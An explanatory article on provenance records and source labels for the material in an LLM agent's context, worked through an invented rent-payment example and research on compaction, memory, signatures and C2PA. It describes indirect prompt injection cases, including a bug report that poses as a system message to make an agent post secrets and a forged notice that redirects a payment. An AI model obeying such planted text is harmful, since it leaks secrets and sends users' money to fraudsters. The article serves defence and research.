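# Source Labels and Provenance Records for Model Context

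## What is a model's context made of?

A large language model takes in text and produces a continuation of it. The text it takes in on one occasion is its context. When the model drives an agent that uses email, search, files or a payment system to work on a task, only a small part of the context comes from the person who set the task. The rest comes from documents, web pages, other people's messages, notes from earlier sessions and summaries written by a model. Source labels and provenance records are data about where each piece came from. The software around the model keeps them because the text alone doesn't reliably show its origin.

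A model's context can contain conflicting instructions even when nobody means any harm. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) lists what its coding agent, Claude Code, receives besides the user's message: a system prompt (the product's standing instructions), project files, packaged guides called skills, and memories the agent saves automatically. When Anthropic's staff read transcripts of their own sessions, they found single requests with contradictory instructions about code comments, which came from the system prompt, the skills and the user.

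### How the harness builds the context

The harness is the ordinary software that assembles the context, runs the tools and stores the history. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which follows the same core cycle as any agent. The harness combines the user's message with standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends the result to the model. The model returns either a finished reply or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named tool with given arguments. If the model returns a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to what it sent before, and sends the longer text back. This repeats until the model returns a finished reply.

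One request can take hundreds of tool calls. When the user writes again, the model receives the earlier conversation along with the new message, so the text grows until it nears the context window, the most text the model can handle in one call.

In an invented example, Dana's employer pays the rent on her flat, so the landlord is listed in the company's register of payees. Dana asks an office assistant to summarise her landlord's latest notice, email the summary to her manager and pay this month's rent. The assistant gets the notice from the mail tool and an account number from the register. It then writes the summary, sends it with the mail tool, and calls the payment tool. By the time of the payment, the model's context contains much more than the one sentence Dana typed. Each separately obtained piece (her message, the notice, the register entry) is a context item.

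### What role tags record

Harnesses partly mark the items. Every item in the list that Codex first sends has a role, and Bolin ranks the roles from highest to lowest priority as system, developer, user and assistant. A tool's output returns as its own type of item, with an identifier that links it to the call that requested it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the ranking behind such roles, the "Chain of Command", which gives each instruction an authority level and resolves conflicts between instructions from OpenAI, developers and users.

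Before the model receives this list, a small program converts it into a single sequence of tokens, the integers that stand for words and fragments of words. OpenAI publishes one such format, called harmony, together with the code that does the conversion. Other model families have their own templates. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) stress in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* that only markers in the sequence separate system instructions, user requests and tool output. The model processes all three with the same machinery, and nothing in its architecture keeps them apart.

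A role tag records which slot the harness put an item into, so text with the user tag was not necessarily typed by a person. Before Codex adds the person's first message, it inserts a message under the user role that describes the working directory and the command shell, and often another that collects instructions from several files. If the working directory changes later, Codex adds another message.

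The tool tag is even vaguer. In Dana's case it covers both a register entry that her finance department maintains and an email that anyone with her address could have sent. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* that role labels separate the user from the tools, but cannot separate a genuine document from a forged one when both arrive through the same tool. The tag also doesn't show when someone wrote the item or whether anything altered it on the way. A provenance record is structured data that holds such facts and points to the item by an identifier.

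### Second-hand text

Much of a working context reaches the model through some intermediate step, and each kind of step hides a different part of the history.

Retrieval is the step that fetches documents. In the older arrangement, the harness searches a document store before it calls the model and pastes in the passages that best match the request. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* reports a move towards "just in time" retrieval, in which the agent holds only file paths, links and stored queries, and opens the material when it needs it. Claude Code does both, loading the project's instruction file at the start and finding other files by search. Just-in-time retrieval makes origins harder to trace because one document can lead to the next. If the assistant opens a link in the landlord's notice, the linked page arrives as another tool result, with the same tag as the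 payee register.

Long-term memory carries information past the end of a session. The agent writes notes to storage outside the context and reads them back later, perhaps weeks later. *Context engineering* (He, 2026), a guide for developers who build on Anthropic's models, describes a research agent that works out in one session that the killifish lives only four to six months and saves a note so that the next session can start from there. The note is in the agent's own words and contains no trace of its sources unless the agent chose to write them down. Memory can also carry information between users. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads one user's private budget, keeps the figures in memory, and then includes them in an answer for somebody else.

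Reports from other agents work similarly. A lead agent can hand part of a job to a sub-agent. According to Anthropic, the sub-agent may use tens of thousands of tokens and often returns a digest of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. The lead agent doesn't receive the pages the digest is based on.

When a long conversation approaches the limit of the context window, the harness can compact it by having a model summarise the earlier turns and continuing from the summary. Anthropic's own service does this at 150,000 tokens unless the developer sets another threshold. Compaction merges user messages, the assistant's replies, tool calls, tool results and even earlier summaries into one block of prose. Tool-result clearing removes less, replacing old tool output with a short placeholder but keeping the record of the call. After compaction, that record survives only if the summarising model included it.

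The summary also needs a role, and harnesses tend to give it the user role. Fei and colleagues found that Claude Code and Codex inserted the summary as a user message at every automatic compaction they observed. The code of eight other harnesses, including Gemini CLI, OpenHands and LangChain, does the same. Codex can also have OpenAI's server do the compaction, which Bolin says returns an encrypted item instead of readable text. A message with the user role can therefore contain a model's summary of text from the user, from documents and from anyone who planted text in those documents.

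### Dana's context before the payment

Suppose Dana's session has already been compacted once, and the harness kept her request alongside the summary. The assistant has just looked at the register and the notice again and is about to pay. The model's context includes these five items.

| Context item | Role tag | Text the model receives | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana's request | user | "Summarise my landlord's notice, email the summary to my manager and pay this month's rent." | Whether Dana typed it or software placed it under her tag |
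| Entry in the company's payee register | tool | "Harbour Lettings, account ending 4417" | Who can edit the register, and when someone last did |
| Emailed notice | tool | "From this month, please pay the rent to the account ending 9082." | Whether the landlord sent it |
| Memory note that the agent wrote last month | tool | "The landlord sends new bank details by email." | Whether Dana told the agent this or the agent picked it up from an email |
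| Compaction summary | user | "To do for Dana: summarise the notice, email it to her manager, pay the rent to the account ending 9082." | Which words are Dana's and which come from the notice |

Landlords do change banks, and an honest notice of a new account could match a fraudulent one word for word, so careful reading alone can't tell them apart. The mismatch with the register is a clue, and a cautious model might stop and ask Dana, but an out-of-date register would produce the same mismatch. The memory note makes the change of account look routine, which is reassuring if Dana supplied the note's content but a warning sign if it came from last month's email.

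The summary is the worst of the five because it puts the account number under the user tag as part of Dana's errand, though she never mentioned an account. The summarising model could have done this while working correctly, since its job was to keep the details that the next steps would need. Fei and colleagues tested a similar rent payment and found that the notice's account often survived compaction.

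They also prove a general result. Suppose a forger copies the format of genuine records and fills in values they could plausibly contain, and nothing else in the text depends on who wrote the record. Then any system that decides from the text alone will accept the forgery exactly as often as it accepts a genuine record. A better prompt or a more capable model does not help, because the text does not show who wrote the record. However, the harness had some of the missing information. It could identify which words came in through Dana's keyboard and which tool returned the notice.

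### Planted text, and a benchmark for it

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker exploits this gap by planting text in material that the agent will read, to steer what the agent does. This differs from direct prompt injection, in which the user's own input overrides the system prompt. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sorts bug reports on a public software project. An attacker files an ordinary-looking report about a failed build and ends it with a paragraph made to look like a system message. The paragraph claims that a maintainer has approved access to the project's secrets, and it tells the agent to read the file that holds them and post its contents as a reply. The paragraph looks odd to a human, but the model receives it and the rest of the report as one string in one tool result, with no difference in syntax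 between them.

Microsoft says that current models are good at resisting obvious attempts of this sort, but that the agent only has to be wrong once. Qu and colleagues call the underlying weakness "attribution confusion", meaning that the agent cannot reliably tell the user's instructions from instructions that someone else embedded in the data. Dana's notice shows that the planted text doesn't have to look like an instruction to a machine, since an account number placed where a letter about rent would normally have one is enough to redirect the money.

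Much of the evidence on defences comes from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for measuring such attacks. It simulates an office workspace, a bank, a travel agency and a Slack chat, with working tools and invented data. The first version has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill from a file, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. Within each setting, the benchmark pairs every user task with every attacker goal, so the bank's 16 tasks and 9 goals make 144 cases. The four settings together make 629. The benchmark places the attacker's text where an outsider could realistically put it, such as in the body of an email.

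The benchmark measures utility and attack success. Utility is the share of tasks that the agent completes for the user. Debenedetti and colleagues measure it both without an attack and under attack, where a case counts only if the agent completes the user's task and causes no adversarial side effects. Attack success is the share of cases in which the attacker achieves their goal. Ordinary code checks both by inspecting the agent's output and the final state of the simulated world, for example whether money moved. The designers didn't use a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

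Neither utility nor attack success means much alone. An agent that refuses every request has an attack success of zero but is useless. In the 2024 tests, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably in part because weaker models often failed at the attacker's task as well as the user's. The two scores do not add up to one, because a confused agent can fail at both tasks. In Dana's case, utility would require the summary to reach her manager's inbox and the rent to reach the landlord's real account. Attack success would be a payment to a fraudster's account ending in 9082.

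The 2024 scores are out of date, but researchers still use the test. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tests 13 models from six providers with it, and *StepGuard* (2026) uses it to report both scores for agents with a guard model in front of their tools. *StepGuard* also uses AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with longer tasks in which some third-party instructions are helpful. This is a fair correction, because a rule that blocks everything an outsider wrote would do well against attacks but would also stop Dana's assistant from reading her landlord's letter.

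### Uses and failures of provenance

Provenance records are useful at three points. When a harness selects what enters the context, it could leave out last month's memory note if the record shows that the note came from an unverified email. Before a tool runs, the harness can apply a policy check, such as refusing to pay any account supplied only by an outside email. After an incident, investigators can use the records to work out how a payment went to the wrong place. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, divides the uses more finely into verification, attribution, debugging, safety enforcement, audit and recovery.

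Policy in particular depends on the label, because that is what the policy check reads. The label can fail to protect Dana in three ways. The harness may wrongly mark the notice as internal because the company's mail server delivered it. Compaction may fold the notice into a summary and lose the link to its source. Or the notice may keep its correct label, external, but the payment tool may send the money without checking the label.

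## What should a provenance record say?

When Dana's assistant is about to pay, a policy check can use only what the harness recorded earlier. The useful facts about the notice fit into five fields: the producer, the retrieval path, the times, the integrity evidence and the trust class. Existing systems record different subsets of these fields, and Wang and colleagues list a unified format among the open problems. *ContextNest* (2026), a system for managing the documents that agents use, tracks which documents informed an interaction, who wrote them and whether anyone has tampered with them. *MemLineage* (2026), which protects agents' long-term memory, also stores a write time, a trust level and a list of parent entries for each memory.

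W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), a general model of provenance from the body that sets web standards, is the closest thing to a shared vocabulary. It has three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an entity, an activity or another agent. Dana, her landlord and the mail program are all agents in this sense.

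PROV's core covers only some of the five fields. The producer is an agent to whom PROV attributes an entity. The retrieval path is a series of activities, and the parent items are entities from which the new one derives. The times are the moments when an activity finishes producing an entity or starts using one. The core has no hash, signature or trust level, so a harness has to add integrity evidence and the trust class through PROV's extension points. PROV also doesn't settle disputes. *The PROV Data Model*, a guide to a software library for the standard, notes that two people can make conflicting statements about the same thing and both are valid PROV.

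### Producer

Most items have an author, a publisher, and a service that delivered them. In Microsoft's example of a malicious bug report, a stranger wrote the report, a software project published it in its public list of issues, and the issue tracker's API delivered it. The API may belong to a reputable company and require a login, but it didn't write the report. A harness that records the tracker as the producer makes the stranger's text look as trustworthy as the tracker.

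The harness can reliably record what it observed, for example that a model it called wrote the compaction summary. It observed only the delivery of the emailed notice, so it depends on the mail server's checks or a signature from the author to establish who wrote it. The sender chose the name in the "From" line, so the harness should store that name as a claim.

*MemLineage* has one field for the writer, which can be the user, a named agent, a named tool or a named external party. This is enough to distinguish the stranger from the tracker, as long as the harness doesn't name a tool as the writer of all the text it returns.

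Sometimes whoever the author acted for matters more than the author. W3C gives the example of a student who publishes a web page at a university department's request, where the request may matter much more than which student did it. PROV calls this relationship delegation. It also applies when the assistant writes a memory note for Dana, because the model produces the note on her behalf. Even fully verifying the producer doesn't show that the content is right, since a real landlord can mistype an account number.

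### Retrieval path

The path is an ordered list of steps. For the notice, the company's mail server accepted the message, the assistant searched Dana's mailbox, and the mail tool returned the newest match and converted it from HTML to plain text. The list should include the search query because it helps explain why the assistant got this item. For example, a search for "new bank details" would favour a fraudulent notice over an ordinary one.

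Each conversion creates a new entity. In W3C's example, driving a car from Boston to Cambridge uses the entity "car in Boston" and creates the entity "car in Cambridge". When an HTML message is converted to plain text, the record should therefore name the original message as the parent of the plain text. The HTML may contain hidden text or links that the plain text lacks, and an investigator needs to know which version the model received.

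The harness can confirm the steps it ran itself. For steps run inside a remote service, it relies on that service's own description, which may be wrong.

Parent items are harder to get right than steps. PROV requires a chain of use and production before one entity can derive from another, but the chain isn't sufficient, because a step can use an item that doesn't affect what it produces. For example, the harness can show that the register entry and the notice were both in the context when the model requested a payment, but not that both affected the request. Wang and colleagues also distinguish influence from support, since a false memory can cause an action without justifying it. So a list of parents shows what could have shaped an item, but doesn't establish that any of them justified it.

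*MemLineage* attaches an attribution weight to each parent. *CONTINUITY* (2026), a design for checking the actions that agents propose, instead uses claims about single values. Each claim contains the location of a field in the action, the identifier of a source, and a hash (a short fingerprint) of the value. For Dana's rent, a claim could link the payment's account field to the register entry and to the hash of the real account number. The checker recomputes the hash from the number actually in the payment, so nobody can reuse the claim for another account.

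*CONTINUITY* also keeps a signed list of the items supplied to the model. The checker can verify the signature, but the harness (the software around the model) has to make sure that the list covers the bytes the model received. If the harness left the notice off the list by mistake, the signature would still be valid.

### Time

A provenance record can usefully include three times: when the item was created, when the harness retrieved it, and when it expires. The harness takes the retrieval time from its own clock. The creation time usually comes from the producer and may be wrong. The sender of an email, for example, can put any date in the header. An expiry date can come from the publisher or from the organisation's own rules, such as a requirement that finance recheck every payee once a year.

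Timestamps can rule out a possible source, because an activity can't be affected by information it hasn't yet used. If the assistant sent the payment at 9:28 and first retrieved the notice at 9:30, the account number came from somewhere else. But timestamps don't show which of two conflicting items is correct. A fraudulent notice is normally newer than the register entry it contradicts, so a rule that prefers the newest information would pick the fraudster's account.

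To be reliable, a date must also be tied to the content. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) examined C2PA, a system of signed histories for media files. They found they could replace the timestamp on a signed image because nothing in the signed data referred to it. The checking tools displayed the new date without a warning. *MemLineage* avoids this by including the write time in the signed fields.

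A signature and the content it covers can expire at different times. Golaszewski and colleagues describe an image from an Arizona Secretary of State pilot project that passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. A harness that treats every failed check as tampering would wrongly flag this image.

### Integrity evidence

Integrity evidence lets a checker detect a change. The simplest kind is a hash, a short value of fixed length computed from an item's bytes. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits, or 64 hexadecimal digits. Its result begins 2cf24dba for "hello" and 185f8db3 for "Hello". The same input always gives the same result, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. The harness computes the hash when the item arrives, stores it, and computes it again later. A match shows that the bytes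 haven't changed. But anyone can compute a hash, so an intruder who can edit both the item and the stored hash can make them match again.

A message authentication code, or MAC, adds a secret key. The harness runs the key and the message through a function and stores the result. HMAC, a widely used version, builds this function from an ordinary hash. A checker repeats the calculation with the same key, and an intruder who doesn't have it can't produce the right code for a changed message. But anyone who can check a code can also create one, so if two companies share a key, neither can prove to a third party which of them made a given code. This rarely matters inside a single harness, where the same software writes and checks the records.

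Digital signatures solve that problem with a pair of keys. The signer uses a private key to compute the signature from the message. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature fits the message, but can't make a new one. The checker relies on a certificate, in which an authority vouches that the public key belongs to a particular person, company or device.

A hash chain protects the order of a series of records by including in each record the hash of the one before it. If someone alters an old record, its hash no longer matches the copy in the next record. Updating that copy changes the next record's hash, and so on to the end of the chain. An intruder who can rewrite every record can rebuild the whole chain, so somebody has to keep a copy of the latest hash out of the intruder's reach. Tamper-evident logs rely on this separate copy, which also reveals whether an intruder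 has removed records from the end.

All four methods work on exact bytes, and the same record can often be encoded in several ways. The signature in *MemLineage* covers every field except itself, and the system fixes the order of the fields and the encoding of numbers. Otherwise an attacker could pass off two different entries under one signature. In ordinary text, an "é" can be one character or an "e" followed by an accent, and the two look identical but have different hashes. *c2pa_unstructured_text*, a library for provenance data in plain text, converts the text to a standard form before hashing because copying and pasting may change it. For source code and other structured text, the corresponding method hashes the raw bytes. A record therefore has to specify which form of the text its hash covers.

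A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed these exact bytes, but it doesn't prove that the content is true. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) makes this point about signed media histories. If Dana's landlord signed every email and a fraudster broke into the landlord's mail system, the fraudster could send a false notice with a valid signature. The notice could also contain an injected instruction, because a signature doesn't show that text is harmless.

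Something like this has happened with cameras. Golaszewski and colleagues describe how Adam Horshack got a Nikon Z6 III to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Afterwards, one checking tool still reported the signature as valid and another reported it as invalid, but neither showed the revocation.

### Trust class

The producer, path, times and integrity evidence describe an item's history. The trust class is a decision that an organisation makes on the basis of that history, and it depends on what the item is for. One can write it as a function:

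trust class = policy(record, purpose)

Suppose finance staff at Dana's company phone every payee before entering an account number in the register, but payees enter their own email addresses through a web form. A sensible policy would class a register entry as "internal system" when the assistant looks up an account number to pay, and as "external" when it looks up an email address. The hash and retrieval path are the same in both cases, but the company checked the account number more carefully.

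An alternative is to split the entry and give every value its own producer. That is more exact, but a large database would need a separate history for each cell. The record would also still need a purpose, because the notice is the best possible source for a summary of the notice but a poor source for the landlord's new account number, even though the same person wrote all of it.

Only the policy software should write the trust class field. If an email contains the words "trust class: internal", they are part of the email and don't set its class. The record should also name the purpose and the version of the policy, so that the harness can recompute the class when the rules change. The class then shows that a known policy gave this result for this record, but not that the policy was wise.

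Real systems also differ in how they handle purpose. *MemLineage* stores one number from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external). These numbers are easy to compare, but the register entry would have the same level for accounts and addresses. *CONTINUITY* comes closer to making trust depend on purpose. It treats outside content as data without authority, but a complete ban on outside values would make the agent useless, since an invoice amount has to come from the invoice. It therefore uses a "typed release", which lets one exact value from one source fill one field of one action. The release specifies the task, the tool, the issuer, an expiry date and a condition the value must meet. A release for the account field of Dana's payment would not let the assistant put the same value in an email.

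### What content credentials add

The harness starts observing an item when it reaches the company, but a content credential can extend the record further back. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose steering committee includes Adobe, the BBC, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, publishes an open specification for attaching a signed history to a file. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the specification's unit, the manifest, as a set of signed assertions about a file's origin, edits and any use of AI, with a cryptographic link to the file.

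If the landlord sent the notice as a PDF with a manifest, the harness could check that the protected bytes hadn't changed since signing and copy the verified details into its record. According to *Frequently Asked Questions on C2PA Content Credentials* (2026) from IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, the tool that made the file signs the manifest, while the publisher signs a separate identity assertion with its own certificate. A manifest without that assertion might identify the PDF program but not the landlord, so the harness would have to be careful about whose name it copied. Either way, IPTC adds, the credential does not establish that the content is factually accurate.

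Security researchers and the industry disagree about how reliable the credentials are. Golaszewski and colleagues found that the signature can leave parts of a file unprotected. They changed the location stored in a photo from a Pixel 10 Pro phone, and an approved checking tool displayed the false location without flagging the change. They advise against relying on C2PA for journalism, financial disclosure or legal evidence. IPTC replies that recent versions have fixed the early problems, for example by requiring secure timestamps. Golaszewski and colleagues credit version 2.3 with adopting some of their suggestions but say that version 2.4, from April 2026, addresses none of their concerns. Their objection about timestamps looks sound if the signed data still doesn't refer to the timestamp, because requiring a timestamp doesn't stop an attacker from swapping it.

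For language models, the bigger limitation is that most of what they read is text. In January 2026, the Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) described text support as limited to formats with room for metadata, such as Office documents and PDFs. The C2PA specification already had a method for plain text. *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text* (Constable and Hadley, 2026) explains that this method uses variation selectors, invisible characters that normally choose between forms of the preceding character. Unicode has 256 of them, one for each possible value of a byte, so any manifest can be written invisibly after the visible words. Constable and Hadley object that this breaks Unicode's rules for those characters. The specification recommends the method only where no other is feasible, and version 2.4 has separate methods for web pages and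 for structured text such as source code.

Few files carry a credential yet. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* reports that by July 2026 a crawler had found manifests on 15 of the 6,845 web images it checked, or 0.22%, and that four of the 15 came from IPTC's own website. The crawler doesn't count text, and nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for text. The share for ordinary emails and web pages is probably lower, because the methods for text are recent and routine processing easily strips embedded data.

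A missing credential means almost nothing at present, though IPTC hopes it will one day be a warning sign. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats a manifest as evidence but draws no conclusion from its absence. If Dana's assistant rejected every notice without a manifest, it would reject nearly all of her legitimate mail.

### Authenticated prompts and hash-chained context

Content credentials sign finished files. *Protecting Context and Prompts* (Rajagopalan and Rao, February 2026) proposes also signing the inputs to an agent's work. Its design has two parts, and the implementation builds on MACAW, a platform that shares its name with Rajagopalan's employer, MACAW Security.

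An authenticated prompt is an instruction packaged with an identifier, a reference to its parent, a policy and a signature over all of these. When an agent breaks a request into smaller instructions, each new one includes the text, identifier and signature of its immediate parent and of the original request. Each prompt therefore includes a fixed amount of history, however long the series of instructions becomes.

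The policy has a list of permitted resources, a list of forbidden resources and a set of constraints. A derived prompt may use only what its parent, the tool and the organisation all permit. It inherits every prohibition and the strictest constraints from the three. Rajagopalan and Rao state as a theorem that a derived prompt never has more permissions than its parent, which follows directly from how they combine the lists.

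The second part, authenticated context, protects the agent's stored history. Each history belongs to one owner and has a sequence number that rises with every step, so a checker rejects an old request that someone sends again. A hash chain links the steps:

Hₙ₊₁ = SHA-256(Hₙ ‖ s ‖ r)

Here Hₙ is the hash before the step, s is the signature on the request that authorised it, r is the result, and ‖ means joining the bytes end to end. If an intruder inserts "User has admin role" into the history, the recomputed hash won't match the stored one.

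Rajagopalan and Rao claim 100% detection of attacks, no false positives and an overhead of 1.8%. The evidence is thin. They divide attacks into six categories, which they call exhaustive, and give one representative attack for each. The main text doesn't report how many times they ran the attacks or how many legitimate requests they used to test for false positives. They promise full details in appendices once a venue accepts the paper. Five of the six attacks have a strict check to stop them. Stopping the sixth, which rewords a forbidden request until it looks innocent, depends on a model or similar scorer that compares the current step with the original request, and Rajagopalan and Rao class that layer as advisory. The results show that the mechanisms can stop the kinds of attack they were built for, but don't provide a usable estimate of the detection rate.

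Dana's rent is a harder test than most of the six. Her request permits the mail tool and the payment tool. The assistant makes an authorised call to the mail tool, which returns the fraudulent notice. The hash chain correctly records the notice as a genuine result, because the tool did return it. The assistant then derives the instruction to pay the account ending 9082 and signs it with its own key. Every signature is valid and the chain is intact, so the payment stops only if the policy restricts which accounts the payment tool may pay. Rajagopalan and Rao accept that their method enforces policies without ensuring that they are complete, and that it doesn't prevent the misuse of legitimate permissions.

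They also define "context" as the application's accumulated state, as distinct from the context window, which is the text a model reads. As with *CONTINUITY*, the harness still has to make sure that the protected history and the model's input agree.

### The record for Dana's notice

A full record for the notice could look like this. The values are invented and the hashes shortened.

```
item: notice-0312

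producer:
  author: unknown ("Harbour Lettings" in the From line, unverified)
  publisher: none verified
  delivered_by: company mail server, through the mail tool

retrieval_path:
  step_1: mail server accepted message M-5521
  step_2: mail tool searched for "landlord notice", took newest match
  step_3: mail tool converted HTML to plain text
  parent: M-5521

time:
  created: 2026-10-01 08:09 UTC (sender's claim)
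  retrieved: 2026-10-05 09:30 UTC (harness clock)
  valid_until: not given

integrity:
  content_hash: SHA-256 of the plain text, 7c41...e09b
  previous_record: SHA-256 of the preceding record, b2d8...51fa
  record_mac: HMAC-SHA-256 over all other fields, 90ce...3a77

trust_class:
  value: external
  purpose: payee account
  policy: payments, version 3
```

The harness stores the text of the notice separately, under the same identifier. The next record in the chain contains a hash of this whole record.

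If someone changes one byte of the stored text, so that the account number ends in 9083 instead of 9082, the content hash check fails because the harness computes a different hash from the altered text. The MAC check passes because the MAC covers the record, which still contains the original hash. The link in the next record passes for the same reason. Other changes produce different combinations of passes and failures.

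| Change | Content hash | MAC on the record | Link in the next record |
|---|---|---|---|
| One digit of the account number in the stored text | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| One digit of the retrieval time in the record | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| The stored text, plus a matching new hash in the record | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| The account number, by a fraudster before sending the email | Passes | Passes | Passes |

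A harness that ran only the MAC check would miss the first change. IPTC's crawler found a real example, an image whose manifest had a valid signature but whose bytes no longer matched the signed hash. IPTC says the usual cause is a delivery network that re-encodes the image. *MemLineage* puts the content itself inside the signed record, so changing a byte would break the signature.

An integrity check can't detect that a fraudster changed the account number before the email arrived, because the harness preserved the email as it was received. In that case, the only grounds for the payment tool to refuse are the unknown author and the class "external".

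## Why keep the record outside the prompt?

A payment check can't rely on a record printed in the prompt, the text the model receives, because the record becomes part of the same text as Dana's notice. The model should probably still see something like "Source: external email, sender unverified" above the notice. Having the harness print this label is the simplest way to use the record, and it takes a few tokens and no extra storage.

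Anyone who knows the format of a source label can copy it. A fraudster could end the notice with "Source: payee register, checked by finance" and the account ending 9082, and the prompt would then contain two labels that look equally official. Special tokens don't remove the problem. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) point out in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* that the markers in chat formats belong to the model's shared vocabulary, so a marker that an attacker gets into a document produces the same input as a real one. A harness can refuse to convert document text into special tokens, but it can't ban the ordinary words used in a fake label. It could also make the boundary hard to fake by enclosing each document between random strings that the sender can't guess, but how much weight the boundary gets still depends on the model.

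A label in the prompt also lasts only until a model rewrites the context. A compaction summary could change "external email, sender unverified" to "the landlord's email" or omit the label, and nothing in the new text would show that a stricter label had existed.

### The text-only bound

A cleverer checker could look for signs of forgery in the text itself. Fei and colleagues prove a limit on how well this can work. Their result about perfect forgeries, which no text-only system can tell from genuine records, is the extreme case of a more general theorem. Take any checker whose input shows nothing about who wrote which words beyond the words themselves. Then

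G − F ≤ d

Here G is the probability that the checker accepts the value in a genuine record, F is the probability that it accepts the value in a forged one, and d is the total variation distance between everything the checker would read in the two cases. The checker can be a series of models, such as one that summarises and another that writes a policy from the summary, so adding another model to read the text doesn't remove the limit.

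To find the total variation distance, compare how often some feature occurs in genuine texts and in forged ones, and take the largest gap that any feature produces. The distance is 0 if both kinds of text follow the same distribution, and 1 if some feature separates them perfectly. As a formula, it is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all possible texts:

d = ½ Σ |P_genuine(t) − P_forged(t)|

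Suppose 5% of genuine rent notices and 15% of forged ones leave out the tenancy reference, and the two kinds are otherwise alike. The distance is 0.1. A checker that refuses every notice without a reference accepts 95% of the genuine notices and 85% of the forgeries. By the theorem, any text-only checker that accepts 95% of the genuine notices must also accept at least 85% of the forgeries, however capable the model behind it.

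The proof is short. For each possible text t, let g(t) be the probability that the checker accepts it. This number can't depend on who wrote t, because the checker sees only t. Averaging g over the genuine texts gives G, and averaging it over the forged texts gives F, so

G − F = Σ g(t) × [P_genuine(t) − P_forged(t)]

Since g(t) lies between 0 and 1, the sum is at most d, and it equals d when the checker always accepts the texts that are more likely to be genuine and always refuses the others.

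So a checker that reaches the limit exists, but building it requires knowing both distributions, and the attacker controls one of them. If the fraudster in the example learns about the missing references, he can put one in every notice, and the checker will accept all his forgeries. The limit is much looser for planted commands than for planted account numbers. Every real rent notice contains an account number, but genuine notices don't tell an AI assistant to ignore its user, so for commands the distance between the distributions can be large and a text-only detector might do well.

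A separate record helps because the checker can read it along with the text, so the relevant distance is now between pairs of a text and its record. Suppose the mail server can verify the sender of 99% of genuine notices and of no forged ones. A checker that accepts only verified notices then accepts 99% of the genuine ones and none of the forgeries. But if the record shows only that both kinds came through the mail tool, the distance is the same as for the text alone. Fei and colleagues prove that this limit applies to their own remedy, which authenticates the user's messages. If the user lets a document supply a value, the text-only bound still applies until someone authenticates the document's source. The separate store therefore preserves only what the harness established when the text arrived.

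### The inseparability argument

The text-only bound applies to any checker, regardless of its internal design. Pant and colleagues examine the internal design of the transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, and argue that it can't by itself guarantee that instructions stay separate from data.

One paper defines a property called semantic-faithful control. Under this property, a model's decisions to refuse a request, call a tool, choose a policy or write to memory may depend on what untrusted text means, but not on how the text encodes that meaning. For example, encoding a request in base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits) or adding a meaningless string to it shouldn't turn a refusal into a tool call.

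Their argument starts with the table that converts each token into a vector. The model uses the same table for all text, so the word "pay" gets the same vector in Dana's request and in the notice. If trusted and untrusted pieces are equally common, the lowest possible error rate for guessing the origin of a piece from its vector is

error = ½ × (1 − d)

where d is again the total variation distance, this time between the vectors of trusted and untrusted text. At a distance of 0.1, even the best guesser is wrong 45% of the time. Perfect recovery needs a distance of 1.

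Next, the model combines the vectors through attention, which computes weighted sums over positions in the context. The state from which the model chooses its next tool call therefore includes a contribution from the notice, which the assistant needs in order to summarise it. Developers can train the model to handle that contribution properly, but training covers finitely many phrasings and the same meaning can be encoded in unlimited ways, so good behaviour on the training examples doesn't guarantee good behaviour on the rest. Pant and colleagues conclude from these steps that no mechanism working only inside the shared network can guarantee semantic-faithful control.

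The theorem applies only if trusted and untrusted text pass through the same network, the network lacks a source tag that users can't forge, and the network itself makes the decisions. The argument also needs the two kinds of text to overlap in the network's internal states. This is plainly true for the initial word vectors, but it is an assumption for the later layers. To support it, the researchers compared 300 instruction texts with 300 user messages inside Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Of the five layers they sampled, the average difference was largest at layer 8 and shrank towards the output. This doesn't prove that the texts overlap, because two groups can be close together without overlapping.

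The impossibility proof shows that training can't certify a model for every encoding, but it doesn't show that every model fails on some encoding. Pant and colleagues tried five injection techniques on two small models, and both models refused all five. The researchers also accept that imperfect defences are still useful.

Semantic-faithful control would not be enough for Dana anyway. The account number is part of the notice's meaning, so a model that paid the account ending 9082 however the notice phrased the request would still satisfy semantic-faithful control. The text-only bound is more relevant to her rent.

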